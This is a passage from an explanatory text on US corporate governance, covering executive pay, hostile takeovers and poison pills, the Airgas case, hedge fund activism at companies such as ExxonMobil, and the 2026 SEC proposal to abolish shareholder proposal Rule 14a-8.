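Jensen and Meckling saw pay as a way to align managers' interests with shareholders'. In *Pay without Performance* (2004), Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that pay can also be a symptom of the conflict between those interests. Directors are supposed to bargain with the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf, but they may owe him their seats, they depend on him for information, and they gain little by offending him. Bebchuk and Fried argued that fear of public outrage limits how much he can take, so he will prefer benefits that investors do not notice, such as generous pensions.

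Stock options can have the same effect. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy a million shares at $50 each. The stock market rises by 20 per cent, but his company's shares rise by only 10 per cent, to $55. He makes $5 million even though the shares did worse than the market. A board bargaining hard for the shareholders could have tied the options to the company's performance against its rivals.

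In *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States*, Steven Kaplan disputes the idea that chief executives' pay has kept climbing. Average pay rose substantially through the 1990s but then declined. Relative to the pay of other highly paid groups, it was about the same as in the early 1990s, and as a proportion of company value it was similar to the late 1970s. Kaplan thinks this points to technology and the growing scale of business. If good decisions are worth more in a larger company, shareholders may gladly pay more for someone who makes them.

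Neither side can easily explain the earlier history. Executive pay changed little between the end of the Second World War and the mid-1970s, even though companies grew considerably and, by Larner's count, most of the largest firms already lacked a controlling shareholder in 1963. So neither growth nor weak shareholders alone is enough to raise pay. Bebchuk and Fried could say that managers feared outrage more in those years. That may be true, but if they explain high pay by managers' power and low pay by managers' restraint, they need a way to measure outrage independently of pay.

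Better evidence comes from comparing companies in the same period. Bebchuk and Fried cited studies in which chief executives earned less where an outside shareholder had a large stake, which suggests that such a shareholder can have some power over pay. Stigler and Friedland had looked for this difference in data from the 1930s and not found it. The newer evidence is less convincing than it could be because large shareholders don't buy into companies at random.

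Some economists became less sceptical of Berle and Means. Medema (2010), in *Roll over George Stigler*, observes that Richard Posner, a judge long associated with the Chicago school of economics, had come to hold views on executive pay similar to those of Berle and Means. The Chicago school had harshly rejected their views for decades.

A manager who can influence his own pay does not necessarily control everything else. If a friendly board overpays the chief executive of a $50 billion company by $10 million a year, the excess costs shareholders 0.02 per cent of their investment. He gets the money partly because hardly anyone finds it worth fighting over. He might still lose a dispute over the sale of the whole company, because enough money would be at stake for someone to organise the other shareholders.

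## Hostile takeovers and the legal defences against them, 1965 to 2011

A shareholder with enough money can remove bad managers by buying other investors' shares and voting them herself, without having to persuade thousands of strangers. The law professor Henry Manne built a theory on this possibility in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). He argued that a manager who ran a company badly was likely to end up answering to a single controlling owner. Most observers at the time thought that managers answered to no one. Forbes had written in 1957, as Cheffins reports, that the manager of the day "works for no single imperious owner".

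The usual method of hostile takeover is a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares at a stated price from anyone who will sell. The offer is hostile if the company's board opposes it.

### How a low share price attracts a buyer

*In Defense of the Corporate Coup*, an article in Reason magazine, describes how hostile takeovers work. If a company's managers do worse than someone else would, its shares trade for less than they could. The low price attracts people who think they can run the company better. They pay a premium over the market price for enough shares to take control, replace the managers and hope to profit as the shares rise.

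Suppose a company has a million shares that trade at $10 but would be worth $15 under good managers. A buyer pays $12 a share for all of them. The sellers gain $2 million and the buyer gains $3 million, less the costs of the bid.

Managers who fear a hostile bid have a reason to keep the share price up even if nobody makes one. By Dahl's measure this is power over managers, but it belongs mainly to people who can raise $12 million at short notice, and the scattered shareholders contribute only their willingness to sell.

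The mechanism depends on share prices tracking the quality of management closely, as Manne assumed they did. It also leaves managers some slack. If a buyer has to pay 38 per cent above the market price, which was typical in the 1980s, a bid is profitable only if the buyer can raise the company's value by more than that. Managers could therefore let the company's value fall to about 72 per cent of its potential before a bid would pay:

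1 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 0.72

### Why shareholders may refuse a good offer

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, argued that a badly run company with scattered shareholders need not be vulnerable to a takeover. For example, a bidder might offer $12 a share for a company whose shares are worth $10 now and would be worth $15 after the takeover. A shareholder with 100 shares knows that her decision will not affect whether the offer succeeds. If it succeeds, each share she has kept will be worth $15. If it fails, her shares will be worth $10 whatever she decided. She therefore keeps them, and so does everyone else. The offer fails, although all of them would have been better off selling at $12.

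Suppose the buyer wants n shares, the bid costs c, and each share will be worth v after the takeover. At a price of p, the buyer's profit is:

profit = n × (v − p) − c

Shareholders sell only if the bid price, p, is at least v, the value of a share after the takeover, so the buyer can never make back the cost of the bid. *Activism and Takeovers* explains that this result is awkward because buying the shares first was supposed to stop other shareholders from free riding on one investor's efforts to improve a company. Grossman and Hart showed that they still free ride, by demanding a price that includes the full value of the improvement.

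Buyers do succeed in practice, and they can get round the problem in several ways. A buyer who already owns 50,000 of the shares gains $250,000 on them when the price rises from $10 to $15, which may cover the costs of the bid. The argument also fails if one shareholder can decide the outcome. Someone with 10 per cent may realise that the bid will fail without her, and that refusing would leave her with shares worth $10 each instead of $12 each in cash. Demsetz and Lehn's figures suggest that shareholders with stakes this large were not rare.

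Grossman and Hart's own solution was for the company's charter to let a successful buyer take some value from shareholders who keep their shares. This rule can benefit shareholders as a group, even though it treats some of them badly. If they expect to lose $4 a share this way, a share they keep is worth only $11, so an offer of $12 becomes attractive.

In a milder version, a buyer who gains a majority votes through a merger that forces out the remaining shareholders at the price the sellers received, so nobody gains by holding out. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan worked out a mechanism of this kind and found it closely related to American takeover law.

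### The takeover wave of the 1980s

Outsiders tried to take over more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies between 1980 and 1990, by Gerald Davis and Suzanne Stout's count. *The Merger Boom*, by Browne and Rosengren, attributes the public's interest in these battles to the size of the targets as well as their number. Size had protected managers in Means's day, because almost nobody could afford a large stake in the Pennsylvania Railroad. High-yield "junk" bonds changed that by letting a buyer borrow most of the price.

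Gregor Andrade, Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford compared mergers of listed American companies over three decades in *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (2001). About 8 per cent of the targets received a hostile bid in 1973–79, 14 per cent in the 1980s and 4 per cent in 1990–98. The median premium in the 1980s was about 38 per cent.

The premium may partly reflect how much managers had been wasting, but a buyer might also pay more because the two businesses fit together or because it has overestimated the target's value. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that part of the gain could come from breaking promises to employees. A new owner could, for example, refuse to pay Blair and Stout's engineer her promised salary.

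*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the empirical research, is harsher and concludes that the market for corporate control yields no meaningful benefits. Studies of completed mergers are poorly suited to settling this, because the threat of a takeover may have best disciplined managers who never received a bid.

In *Eclipse of the Public Corporation* (1989), Michael Jensen argued that the takeover wave was the start of a larger change, because the widely held company had outlived its usefulness in many parts of the economy. Companies in slow-growing industries earned more cash than they could profitably invest, and their managers preferred spending it to paying it out. In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors borrows heavily to buy the whole company. The managers then have to use the cash to repay lenders or the company goes bankrupt, and each investor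 owns a large enough stake to have a reason to watch them closely. The largest example was the buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts's purchase of RJR Nabisco for about $25 billion.

Jensen described a way to reunite ownership and control, which would reduce agency costs. Buyouts reunited them only partly, because buyout firms invest mostly other people's money. A pension fund that puts $100 million into a buyout fund does not choose who manages the companies the buyout firm acquires.

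His forecast has a mixed record. The junk-bond market collapsed around the time he made it, and hostile bids became much rarer. The number of listed American companies did fall by about half between 1996 and 2012, according to Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz, but most of the largest ones remained listed.

### How a poison pill works

Directors worried about a gap in takeover law. A merger needed the board's approval before shareholders could vote on it, but the statute gave the board no role when a buyer made a tender offer directly to shareholders. Chandler (2011), in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, notes that William Allen, an earlier head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, had called this an anomaly. Lawyers invented the poison pill partly to close this gap.

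The board gives shareholders a right that becomes valuable only if somebody buys more than a set percentage of the company without its consent. The buyer's rights are void. Suppose there are 100 shares worth $10 each, the limit is 15 per cent, and a buyer acquires 20 shares. Each of the other 80 shares now carries a right to buy two new shares for $10 in total, half their market price. If the holders use all 80 rights, the company issues 160 shares and receives $800.

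| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 100 | 260 |
| Value of the company | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Value of each share | $10.00 | $6.92 |
| Buyer's stake | 20% | 7.7% |
| Value of buyer's shares | $200 | $138 |

The buyer loses about 31 per cent of its investment to the other shareholders, so buyers almost always stop below the limit. The board can cancel the rights for a trivial sum if it likes an offer, so a buyer has to persuade the directors or replace them. Boards can generally adopt a pill without asking shareholders.

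### What the Delaware courts allowed

Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions. They look harder at how a board decided to resist an unwanted offer, as Open Casebook's *Takeovers* explains, because directors who fight off a bidder may be protecting their own jobs.

The Delaware Supreme Court set the standard in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). Mesa had offered cash for just enough shares to reach a majority and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in risky debt. Such a two-tier bid can reverse the free-rider problem. Suppose shares are worth $11 and a buyer offers $12 for 51 per cent of them, planning to pay $8 for the rest. The average price is about $10, but each shareholder rushes to sell for fear of being left with $8.

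Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back shares from everyone except Mesa, and the court allowed it. The directors had to show that they had reasonable grounds for seeing a threat to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to that threat.

Later that year, in *Moran v. Household International*, the same court upheld a poison pill that a board had adopted before any bidder appeared. It said directors could not arbitrarily refuse to cancel the pill when a real offer came. It also thought a bidder could get round the pill by persuading shareholders to replace the board. All of Household's directors stood for election every year, so a bidder could have replaced the whole board with one successful campaign.

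In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's board had decided to sell the company and favoured one buyer over another. The court held that once a sale or break-up was inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price. The rule protects shareholders' money more than their power, because directors still run the auction and usually decide whether to hold one.

For a while it seemed that a poison pill might only let a board delay a takeover. In 1988 Interco's directors used one to block a cash offer of $74 a share for the whole company, while promoting a restructuring that they valued at $76 a share or more. Chancellor Allen accepted that a low offer could be a threat even if it did not pressure shareholders into selling, because the board might negotiate a better price or present an alternative. But he ordered the directors to cancel the pill once it had served that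 purpose and let the shareholders choose.

The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Paramount v. Time* (1990). Time had agreed to merge with Warner Communications, and its shareholders were about to vote on the deal when Paramount offered them cash for their shares. Time's directors restructured the merger as a purchase of Warner, which did not require a shareholder vote. The court allowed this and said that directors may not delegate to shareholders the choice of a time frame for corporate goals. The case is a clear example of managerial power on the agenda test, since the directors took the decision away from shareholders before they could vote.

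State legislatures added other obstacles. Under section 203 of Delaware's corporation statute, a buyer that acquires a large stake without the board's prior approval cannot merge with the company for three years, unless it meets certain conditions. The delay makes it harder for the buyer to force out the remaining shareholders, which brings back some of the free-rider problem. Indiana took away a large buyer's votes until the other shareholders agreed to restore them, which at least left the decision with shareholders. Many states also let directors consider employees and local communities when judging a bid, much as Dodd had wanted in 1932.

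### Air Products against Airgas

Airgas, which sold industrial gases in cylinders, had a poison pill with a 15 per cent limit and a staggered board. Shareholders elected only three of its nine directors each year, so replacing a majority took two annual meetings. Its founder and chief executive, Peter McCausland, owned about 9.5 per cent of the shares.

In October 2009 a competitor, Air Products, privately offered to buy Airgas for $60 a share in its own stock. Airgas's board unanimously refused, and refused again when Air Products offered $62, partly in cash. In February 2010 Air Products made an offer directly to shareholders of $60 in cash for every share. Airgas's shares had traded below $42 the week before. Air Products promised a later merger that would pay any remaining shareholders the same price, so the offer put no pressure on anyone to sell early.

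Airgas's board called the price grossly inadequate. In April it changed the company's bylaws so that it could postpone the annual meeting, which gave it more time to make its case. Air Products nominated three candidates for the board, promising they would be independent. It raised its offer to $63.50 in July and $65.50 in September. Days before the meeting, Airgas's leaders met 25 to 30 shareholders, mostly institutions and funds that speculate on takeovers. None asked the company to sell at $65.50, but all wanted it to negotiate.

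On 15 September the shareholders elected all three nominees, and McCausland lost his seat. They also voted to hold the next annual meeting in January, which would have allowed a second election within four months. Eight days later the board created a tenth seat and gave it to McCausland. The Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Ridgely, then struck down the January date because annual meetings had to be about a year apart.

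Air Products' nominees to the Airgas board came to oppose its offer. They questioned the managers' five-year plan and pressed the board to hire a third investment bank, which agreed with the first two that the offer was too low. When Air Products made a "best and final" offer of $70 a share in December, all ten directors rejected it, saying that Airgas was worth at least $78 a share in a sale. One of the nominees, John Clancey, told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill." He feared that without the pill, holders of 51 per cent of the shares might sell, leaving the other shareholders with little choice.

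Air Products asked the court to remove the pill. Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, saw no real threat in the offer. The shareholders were sophisticated, the board had had more than a year to make its case, and Clancey himself had testified that the shareholders had all the information they could want. But Chandler thought the Supreme Court's decisions bound him. Under those decisions, an inadequate price counted as a threat because shareholders might disbelieve the board and sell too cheaply. On 15 February 2011 he ruled that the power to defeat such an offer "ultimately lies with the board of directors". Air Products then withdrew its offer.

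This is unusually good evidence for the conflict test. McCausland testified that he expected shareholders to sell a majority of the shares at $70 if the board let the offer proceed, and Chandler treated that likelihood as part of the threat the board could defend against. The directors prevailed against the shareholders' wishes. The conflict is less clear at $65.50, because the shareholders had asked for negotiations and the two companies met in November, though they remained far apart on price.

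The selection test leads to a different conclusion. Shareholders had removed the founder from the board and could have elected three more directors at the next meeting. But Air Products said it would not wait that long, and it would have needed candidates who still favoured the sale after joining the board. As in McDiarmid's case, shareholders won a vote but did not get the sale they wanted.

Nine of the ten Airgas directors who blocked Air Products' bid were independent outsiders, including three whom Air Products had picked, so the result was not simply a win for the managers. The directors relied on a plan that the managers had prepared, but they had three banks check it. One of Air Products' directors testified that he would use every legal means to block an unfair offer for his company.

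### The later sale price

In November 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, or more than $10 billion. The board's defenders cite this as proof that it was right to refuse $70. A shareholder who had taken the $70 in February 2011 and put it into the S&P 500 would have had about $110, before dividends, when the sale closed in May 2016, less than the $143 received by those who kept their Airgas shares.

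But many of the shareholders who wanted to sell in 2011 were short-term investors who had probably sold their shares long before 2016. One success is also weak evidence of how boards usually do. Yahoo's directors turned down $31 a share from Microsoft in 2008, and Yahoo's shares traded below $10 before the end of the year.

Even if the Airgas directors judged the price perfectly, the sale to Air Liquide is relevant to the benefit test, not to who had power. The directors would have had the same power in 2011 if Air Liquide had later paid only $40 a share.

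## Activist investors and shareholder proposals, 1992 to 2026

Air Products wanted to buy all of Airgas, so a poison pill with a 15 per cent limit could stop it. An activist investor can stay below such a limit because it buys a small stake and then tries to win other shareholders' votes for its plan. Many activists are hedge funds, which are private investment partnerships for institutions and wealthy people.

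Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008) explain in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* why hedge funds are better suited to activism than most institutions. Mutual funds have to spread their money over many companies, and some belong to financial groups that sell services to those companies. A hedge fund can concentrate on a few companies, and its managers typically keep 20 per cent of the gains. Earlier campaigns by pension funds and mutual funds had brought only small changes in governance and had no measurable effect on share prices.

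### How a small stake can win

An activist investor usually begins a campaign by quietly buying shares. Once it owns more than 5 per cent of the company and wants to influence management, it has to file a Schedule 13D with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stating its purpose. The SEC has cut the deadline for filing from ten days to five business days. The activist then presents its plan to the board or the public and, if the directors resist, threatens to nominate candidates against them. To win a vote, it needs the support of large institutional investors, many of which take voting advice from firms such as Institutional Shareholder Services.

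Many campaigns never reach a vote. In November 2005 a hedge fund called Pirate Capital disclosed a 7.9 per cent stake in James River Coal. Three months later it wrote that the senior managers were not up to the job, and demanded that the board cancel its poison pill and consider selling the company. In March 2006 the company hired Morgan Stanley to look for bidders. Pirate then demanded board seats, and in August it got three in return for dropping its shareholder proposals.

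The activist pays for the campaign but shares the gain with every other shareholder. If it holds a fraction s of the shares, the campaign adds G to the company's value and costs c, its profit is:

profit = s × G − c

Suppose a campaign costs $4 million and adds 7 per cent to the value of a company worth $1 billion. An activist with 9.1 per cent of the shares, the median stake in Brav and colleagues' sample, gains about $6.4 million, which leaves a profit of $2.4 million after paying for the campaign. A shareholder with 1 per cent would gain $0.7 million and lose $3.3 million after paying for the same campaign. The other shareholders still free ride, as in Grossman and Hart's model, but the activist has already bought its stake at close to the old price and does not need their shares.

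### Rules that made campaigns cheaper

Until 1992, shareholders who discussed a coming vote with more than ten others risked breaking the rules on soliciting proxies unless they first filed with the SEC. That year the SEC let shareholders who were not collecting proxies talk freely and announce how they would vote. It also made running for a minority of board seats easier by letting a challenger fill the rest of its proxy card with the company's candidates.

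Many large companies adopted majority voting from about 2005. Under this rule, an unopposed director who fails to win a majority of the votes cast must usually offer to resign. The board normally decides whether to accept the resignation, so shareholders can embarrass a director more easily than they can remove him.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave shareholders a "say on pay", an advisory vote on executives' pay at least once every three years. The board can ignore the result, but the votes provide a measure of investors' outrage that does not depend on how much the executives were paid. Bebchuk and Fried's theory of pay had lacked such a measure.

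The universal proxy card, in force for contested elections since September 2022, removed another obstacle to shareholders' choice of directors. Each side used to send out its own proxy card, and a shareholder who voted by proxy had to choose one. Someone who wanted nine of the company's candidates and one of the challenger's often could not vote that way without attending the meeting. Both cards now list every candidate, though the challenger must solicit holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power.

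### How often activists win

Brav and colleagues built their sample from Schedule 13D filings from 2001 to 2006, and added 27 campaigns by funds with smaller stakes, found through news searches. The sample covered 236 hedge funds and 882 target companies. Funds achieved their main stated goal in 40.6 per cent of cases and won major concessions in another 25.8 per cent. Fewer than 30 per cent of the campaigns were openly hostile, and in nearly half the fund announced only a general plan to talk to management about raising the company's value.

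Cooperative campaigns are weak evidence about shareholder power, since the managers may have wanted the same thing. Attempts to remove the chief executive, all of which were hostile, are better evidence. The fund succeeded in 39.7 per cent of these attempts, and in another 29.3 per cent the chief executive stayed but adopted policies similar to those the fund had proposed.

Across the sample, chief executives' pay fell by about $1 million on average in the year after a campaign began. Chief executive turnover rose by almost 10 percentage points, after controlling for industry, size and valuation. On Dahl's measure, activists would have a power of about 0.1 over whether the chief executive stays, if turnover at the target companies would otherwise have matched that at similar companies. Their power is probably somewhat less, because activists have reason to choose companies whose chief executive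 is already at risk of losing the job.

Bebchuk had reached a much bleaker view of shareholders' power in *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* (2007). He counted elections in which a rival team offered to run the company better, excluding takeover contests, and found about a dozen a year between 1996 and 2005. Only 24 over the decade were at companies worth more than $200 million, and the challengers won eight of those.

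Both findings can be right, because Bebchuk counted elections, while most of the campaigns that Brav and colleagues studied did not need one. Directors who expect to lose may settle, as James River's did. But a threat works only if directors believe the activist would carry it out, and with less than one successful challenge a year at sizable companies, most boards had little reason to worry. The hedge funds' record shows that a shareholder who is willing to fight has real power, but Bebchuk's count suggests that few were willing, especially at the large companies that Berle and Means wrote about. Relatively few of the hedge funds' targets were large either.

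Activist campaigns are now common. In a review of campaigns up to 2011, Brav, Jiang and Kim estimated that activist hedge funds targeted 200 to 300 listed American companies a year. Barclays, which uses a different definition, counted 243 campaigns worldwide in 2024.

### Do the gains last?

In the study by Brav and colleagues, targets' shares rose about 7 per cent more than the market's movements would explain, from twenty days before the filing to twenty days after it, and did not fall back over the following year. The activism itself seems to account for some of this rise, not just hedge funds' skill at finding cheap shares and other investors copying them. The rise was only slightly smaller when the fund had already disclosed a substantial holding, so that the activism was the main news. When a fund sold out, prices fell only if its campaign had failed.

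Share prices rose most when the activist wanted the company sold. Campaigns about governance, including attempts to remove takeover defences or the chief executive, had no statistically significant effect on the share price. Investors may therefore have been responding partly to the hope of a takeover premium, which they could receive if the board agreed to a sale, either willingly or under pressure.

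Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, argued that such gains come at the company's long-term expense. An activist might push for cuts to research, for example, and sell its shares before the damage shows. Lipton challenged supporters of activism to look at how companies fared more than two years after a campaign began.

In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) studied about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 and followed each target for five years. They measured performance with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. The targets had been doing worse than their industry when the activists arrived, and their Q was higher three, four and five years later. Using three standard methods of measuring share returns, the researchers found no sign that the initial gain reversed.

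They also looked for harm where critics most expected it. They found no long-term decline after hostile campaigns, or after campaigns that increased debt, raised payouts or cut investment. Shareholders who stayed did not suffer unusual losses in the three years after the activist's stake fell below 5 per cent. Companies that activists had targeted shortly before the 2008 financial crisis did no worse during it than other companies.

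This is strong evidence against the claim that activism usually wrecks companies, but weaker evidence that activism improves them, because companies that are doing badly often recover anyway. Suppose a target's Q rises from 1.0 to 1.2 over five years, while that of a similar company that no activist approached rises from 1.0 to 1.3. The target has improved, but it might have improved more if left alone.

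In 2015, Martijn Cremers and three colleagues matched activists' targets with companies that had performed equally badly and found that the targets' value recovered less. Lipton's law firm, Wachtell Lipton, welcomed the result and praised its econometrics in *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value* (2015), although Lipton had earlier urged people to trust business leaders' experience over empirical studies. Whether activism caused the weaker recovery depends on whether the matched companies really were similar to the targets. If activists choose companies with problems that do not show up in the accounts, those companies would have recovered more slowly even without activists.

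The dispute is about the benefit test, not about whether activists have power.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In the most famous campaign, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 announced in December 2020 that it wanted to change the board of ExxonMobil, one of the largest companies in the United States. Exxon was about to report a loss of $22 billion for the year. The fund held about 0.02 per cent of the shares, worth some $40 million. It argued that Exxon had spent too much on poor projects, had no convincing plan for a world that used less oil, and lacked independent directors with experience in the energy industry. It nominated four candidates for the twelve-member board.

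Exxon opposed all four of Engine No. 1's candidates for its board. The California teachers' pension fund supported the campaign from the start, and other large public pension funds joined it. The decisive support came from the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of Exxon's shares, roughly a thousand times as many as Engine No. 1. BlackRock voted for three of the candidates, Vanguard for two, and State Street for some. Three of the candidates won seats in the May 2021 election.

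The shareholders clearly prevailed over the managers on who should sit on the board, but it is harder to say what else they won. Engine No. 1 never had control in Means's sense, because three directors cannot outvote nine. Its supporters also had different priorities, with some caring most about the climate and others about wasteful spending.

In January 2022 Exxon set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal does not cover emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Three months later it sued two investment groups to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, and they withdrew it. Exxon's share price more than doubled between the start of the campaign and the end of 2022, but oil prices also rose sharply.

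The campaign reportedly cost Engine No. 1 about $12.5 million. To recover that from its Exxon shares alone, it would have needed the campaign itself to raise their price by 31 per cent:

12.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 31%

The fund may have had other rewards in mind, since it launched an index fund for the public within weeks of the vote and the publicity probably helped. Holders of 0.02 per cent are therefore unlikely to mount such contests often, even though the election showed that one can win.

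### Institutions that support campaigns but do not start them

The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon had described this division of labour in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (2013). By then institutions held more than 70 per cent of the shares of the thousand largest American companies. Ownership was far less scattered than in 1932, so a few dozen fund managers could in principle remove almost any board. Gilson and Gordon called these managers "rationally reticent", meaning they had good reasons to respond to other people's proposals but not to make their own.

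A fund manager attracts clients by outperforming rival funds. If she spends $1 million to improve a company that her rivals also hold, their funds gain too, but only hers has paid. Voting on a plan that someone else has researched costs much less. Activists do the work that fund managers have little incentive to do. They find the underperforming company, work out a plan and pay for the campaign, but they succeed only if institutional investors find the plan convincing.

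Fama and Jensen had similarly divided decisions inside a company between those who propose and those who approve. Gilson and Gordon apply this division to shareholders. The institutions have a great deal of power on the selection test, but activists and managers have most of the power on the agenda test. A change that would never earn an activist a profit, such as making a well-run company a little more careful with its customers' data, may never be proposed, even if most shareholders would vote for it.

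The institutions have some indirect influence over the agenda, because an activist will not spend millions of dollars on a plan they are sure to reject. They can also tell directors privately what they would support. But they are still choosing among plans that other people thought worth developing.

### Proposals on the company's own ballot

SEC Rule 14a-8 gives much smaller shareholders a way to raise questions. Since 1942, this rule or its predecessor has required companies to print qualifying shareholders' proposals in the proxy materials they send to all shareholders. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that a company must include a proposal unless one of 13 exceptions applies. Shareholders qualify with $25,000 of stock held for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three.

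Shareholder proposals are almost always advisory, so a board can lose the vote and do nothing. They still weaken managers' control of the agenda, because someone with $2,000 of stock can put a question to all the shareholders at the company's expense. *ExxonMobil* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that in 2021 Exxon's shareholders approved requests for reports on lobbying, and in 2022 they approved a request for an analysis of future scenarios. The number of proposals at Exxon reached 13 in 2023 and fell to none in 2025.

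For decades SEC staff informally judged whether a company could leave out a shareholder proposal. In November 2025 they stopped doing so in almost all cases. A company could still get a no-objection letter from the staff if it said it had a proper basis for excluding the proposal. In August 2026 the SEC ended the one remaining exception, for proposals that state law might not allow.

Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19 per cent fewer than the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Social proposals fell from 209 to 141 and environmental proposals from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about 21 per cent. The share that reached a vote increased slightly, from 60 to 63.5 per cent, so companies do not seem to have made much use of their new freedom to exclude proposals. Shareholders may have held back proposals they expected companies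 to exclude, but social and environmental proposals had already been declining for several years.

Shareholders brought six lawsuits over excluded proposals during the season, after about fifty years with almost none. When AT&T left out a request for workforce diversity data, several New York pension funds sued, and the company soon agreed to include it. A pension fund can afford to sue more easily than a shareholder with $2,000 of stock.

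### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. Its main argument is that it has no authority to decide which proposals a company must put on the ballot, because that is a matter for state law. Congress gave the SEC power over the solicitation of proxies, which the SEC now reads as power to require disclosure and prohibit misleading statements. A&O Shearman point out that if the SEC lacks authority over what goes on the ballot now, it presumably lacked it for many of the decades in which it enforced the rule.

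The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also gives practical reasons. It says that managers rarely support the proposals, most fail, and companies bear costs that nobody expected in 1942. It also says that shareholders can use a proposal as leverage in negotiations or to promote causes that most other shareholders do not share, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own rules.

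The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants to keep the rule on shareholder proposals. In *Shareholder Proposals*, the Council argues that a proposal is an inexpensive way to warn a board and much less disruptive than a campaign to remove directors. This matters most to investors who hold the whole market and cannot sell a disappointing company. The Council also notes that shareholders withdraw many proposals after reaching an agreement with the company. Counting only the proposals that win a majority therefore understates their influence, just as counting elections understates the influence of activists.

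The two sides also disagree about the rule's costs and benefits. James McRitchie, who campaigns for the rule, reports in *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026) that the SEC expects abolition to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 a proposal, but puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3 per cent rise in the share price, or $130 million at a company worth $10 billion. They compared proposals that narrowly passed with others that narrowly failed, which is a good method because the companies should otherwise be similar. But the result applies only to close votes on governance, so it cannot show that the average proposal is worth $49,000.

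A second part of the plan would strengthen the managers' proxy machinery, which Means described as a source of their control. Without Rule 14a-8, more shareholders would have to send out their own proxy materials. Shareholders who return the company's proxy card give the managers general authority to vote their shares. The SEC would let managers use that authority to vote against a proposal missing from the card, unless the shareholder ticks a box to prevent it. If holders of 55 per cent of the shares returned the card without ticking the box, the managers could defeat the proposal even if none of those shareholders had an opinion on it.

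Rule 14a-8 was still in force on 1 December 2026. The comment period on the SEC's proposal to rescind it had closed on 20 November. McRitchie thought a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season, but A&O Shearman thought a final decision was unlikely to affect that season. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) describes approval as likely, since all the current commissioners are Republicans, but predicts strong opposition and possibly a lawsuit.

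### Texas and the move of ExxonMobil

If the SEC abolishes the rule, state law and companies' own rules will determine who can make a proposal. A 2025 Texas law lets certain listed companies set much higher requirements. Under them, a shareholder must hold at least $1 million of voting stock or 3 per cent of the votes for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, the federal thresholds let people with tiny stakes pursue their own agendas at other shareholders' expense.

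A large pension fund can easily meet the $1 million requirement, but soliciting two-thirds of the votes is harder because it makes an advisory proposal almost as much work as a contest for board seats. The limits apply only if a company adopts them. According to Winston & Strawn's *Texas Governor Signs Law to Raise the Bar for Shareholder Proposals*, the company must be a Texas corporation with either its main office in the state or a listing on an approved Texas exchange, and it must amend its governing documents and notify its shareholders.

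Exxon's shareholders voted in May 2026 to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. The move won 71.3 per cent of the votes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*, even though ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, had recommended voting against it. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Is Headed Home* (2026) takes the result as a sign that investors broadly accept Texas law, since Exxon has no dominant shareholder who could have decided the vote. The shareholders may have seen little to lose because Exxon has not adopted the higher thresholds that Texas law allows, but the move lets the company adopt them later.

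Since September 2025, Exxon has also let small investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board at every meeting. They can cancel or override the instruction, and can exclude contested elections and major transactions from it. *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* (Wilson, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 shareholders with over 3 per cent of the shares had enrolled by March 2026. Their holdings were far too small to explain the size of the Texas vote.

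Exxon's programme, which lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board, could become more important. Exxon says that individuals hold about 40 per cent of its shares and that 75 per cent of them have usually not voted. If that means 75 per cent of their shares, about 30 per cent of all votes go unused. Enrolling half of those would give the board a dependable 15 per cent, more than any single institution is likely to have. New York City's comptroller criticised the programme as "robo-voting" and proposed, on behalf of a police pension fund, that Exxon offer other standing instructions too. Exxon replied that this would be illegal and unworkable, and the proposal got 23.5 per cent of the votes.

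## Index funds and the votes of their investors, 2000 to 2026

People who hold Exxon through an index fund do not receive a ballot, unlike the small investors whom Exxon invited to vote with its board. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500, and charges very little because nobody has to choose the shares. The investor owns shares in the fund, the fund owns shares in the companies, and the firm that manages the fund casts the votes.

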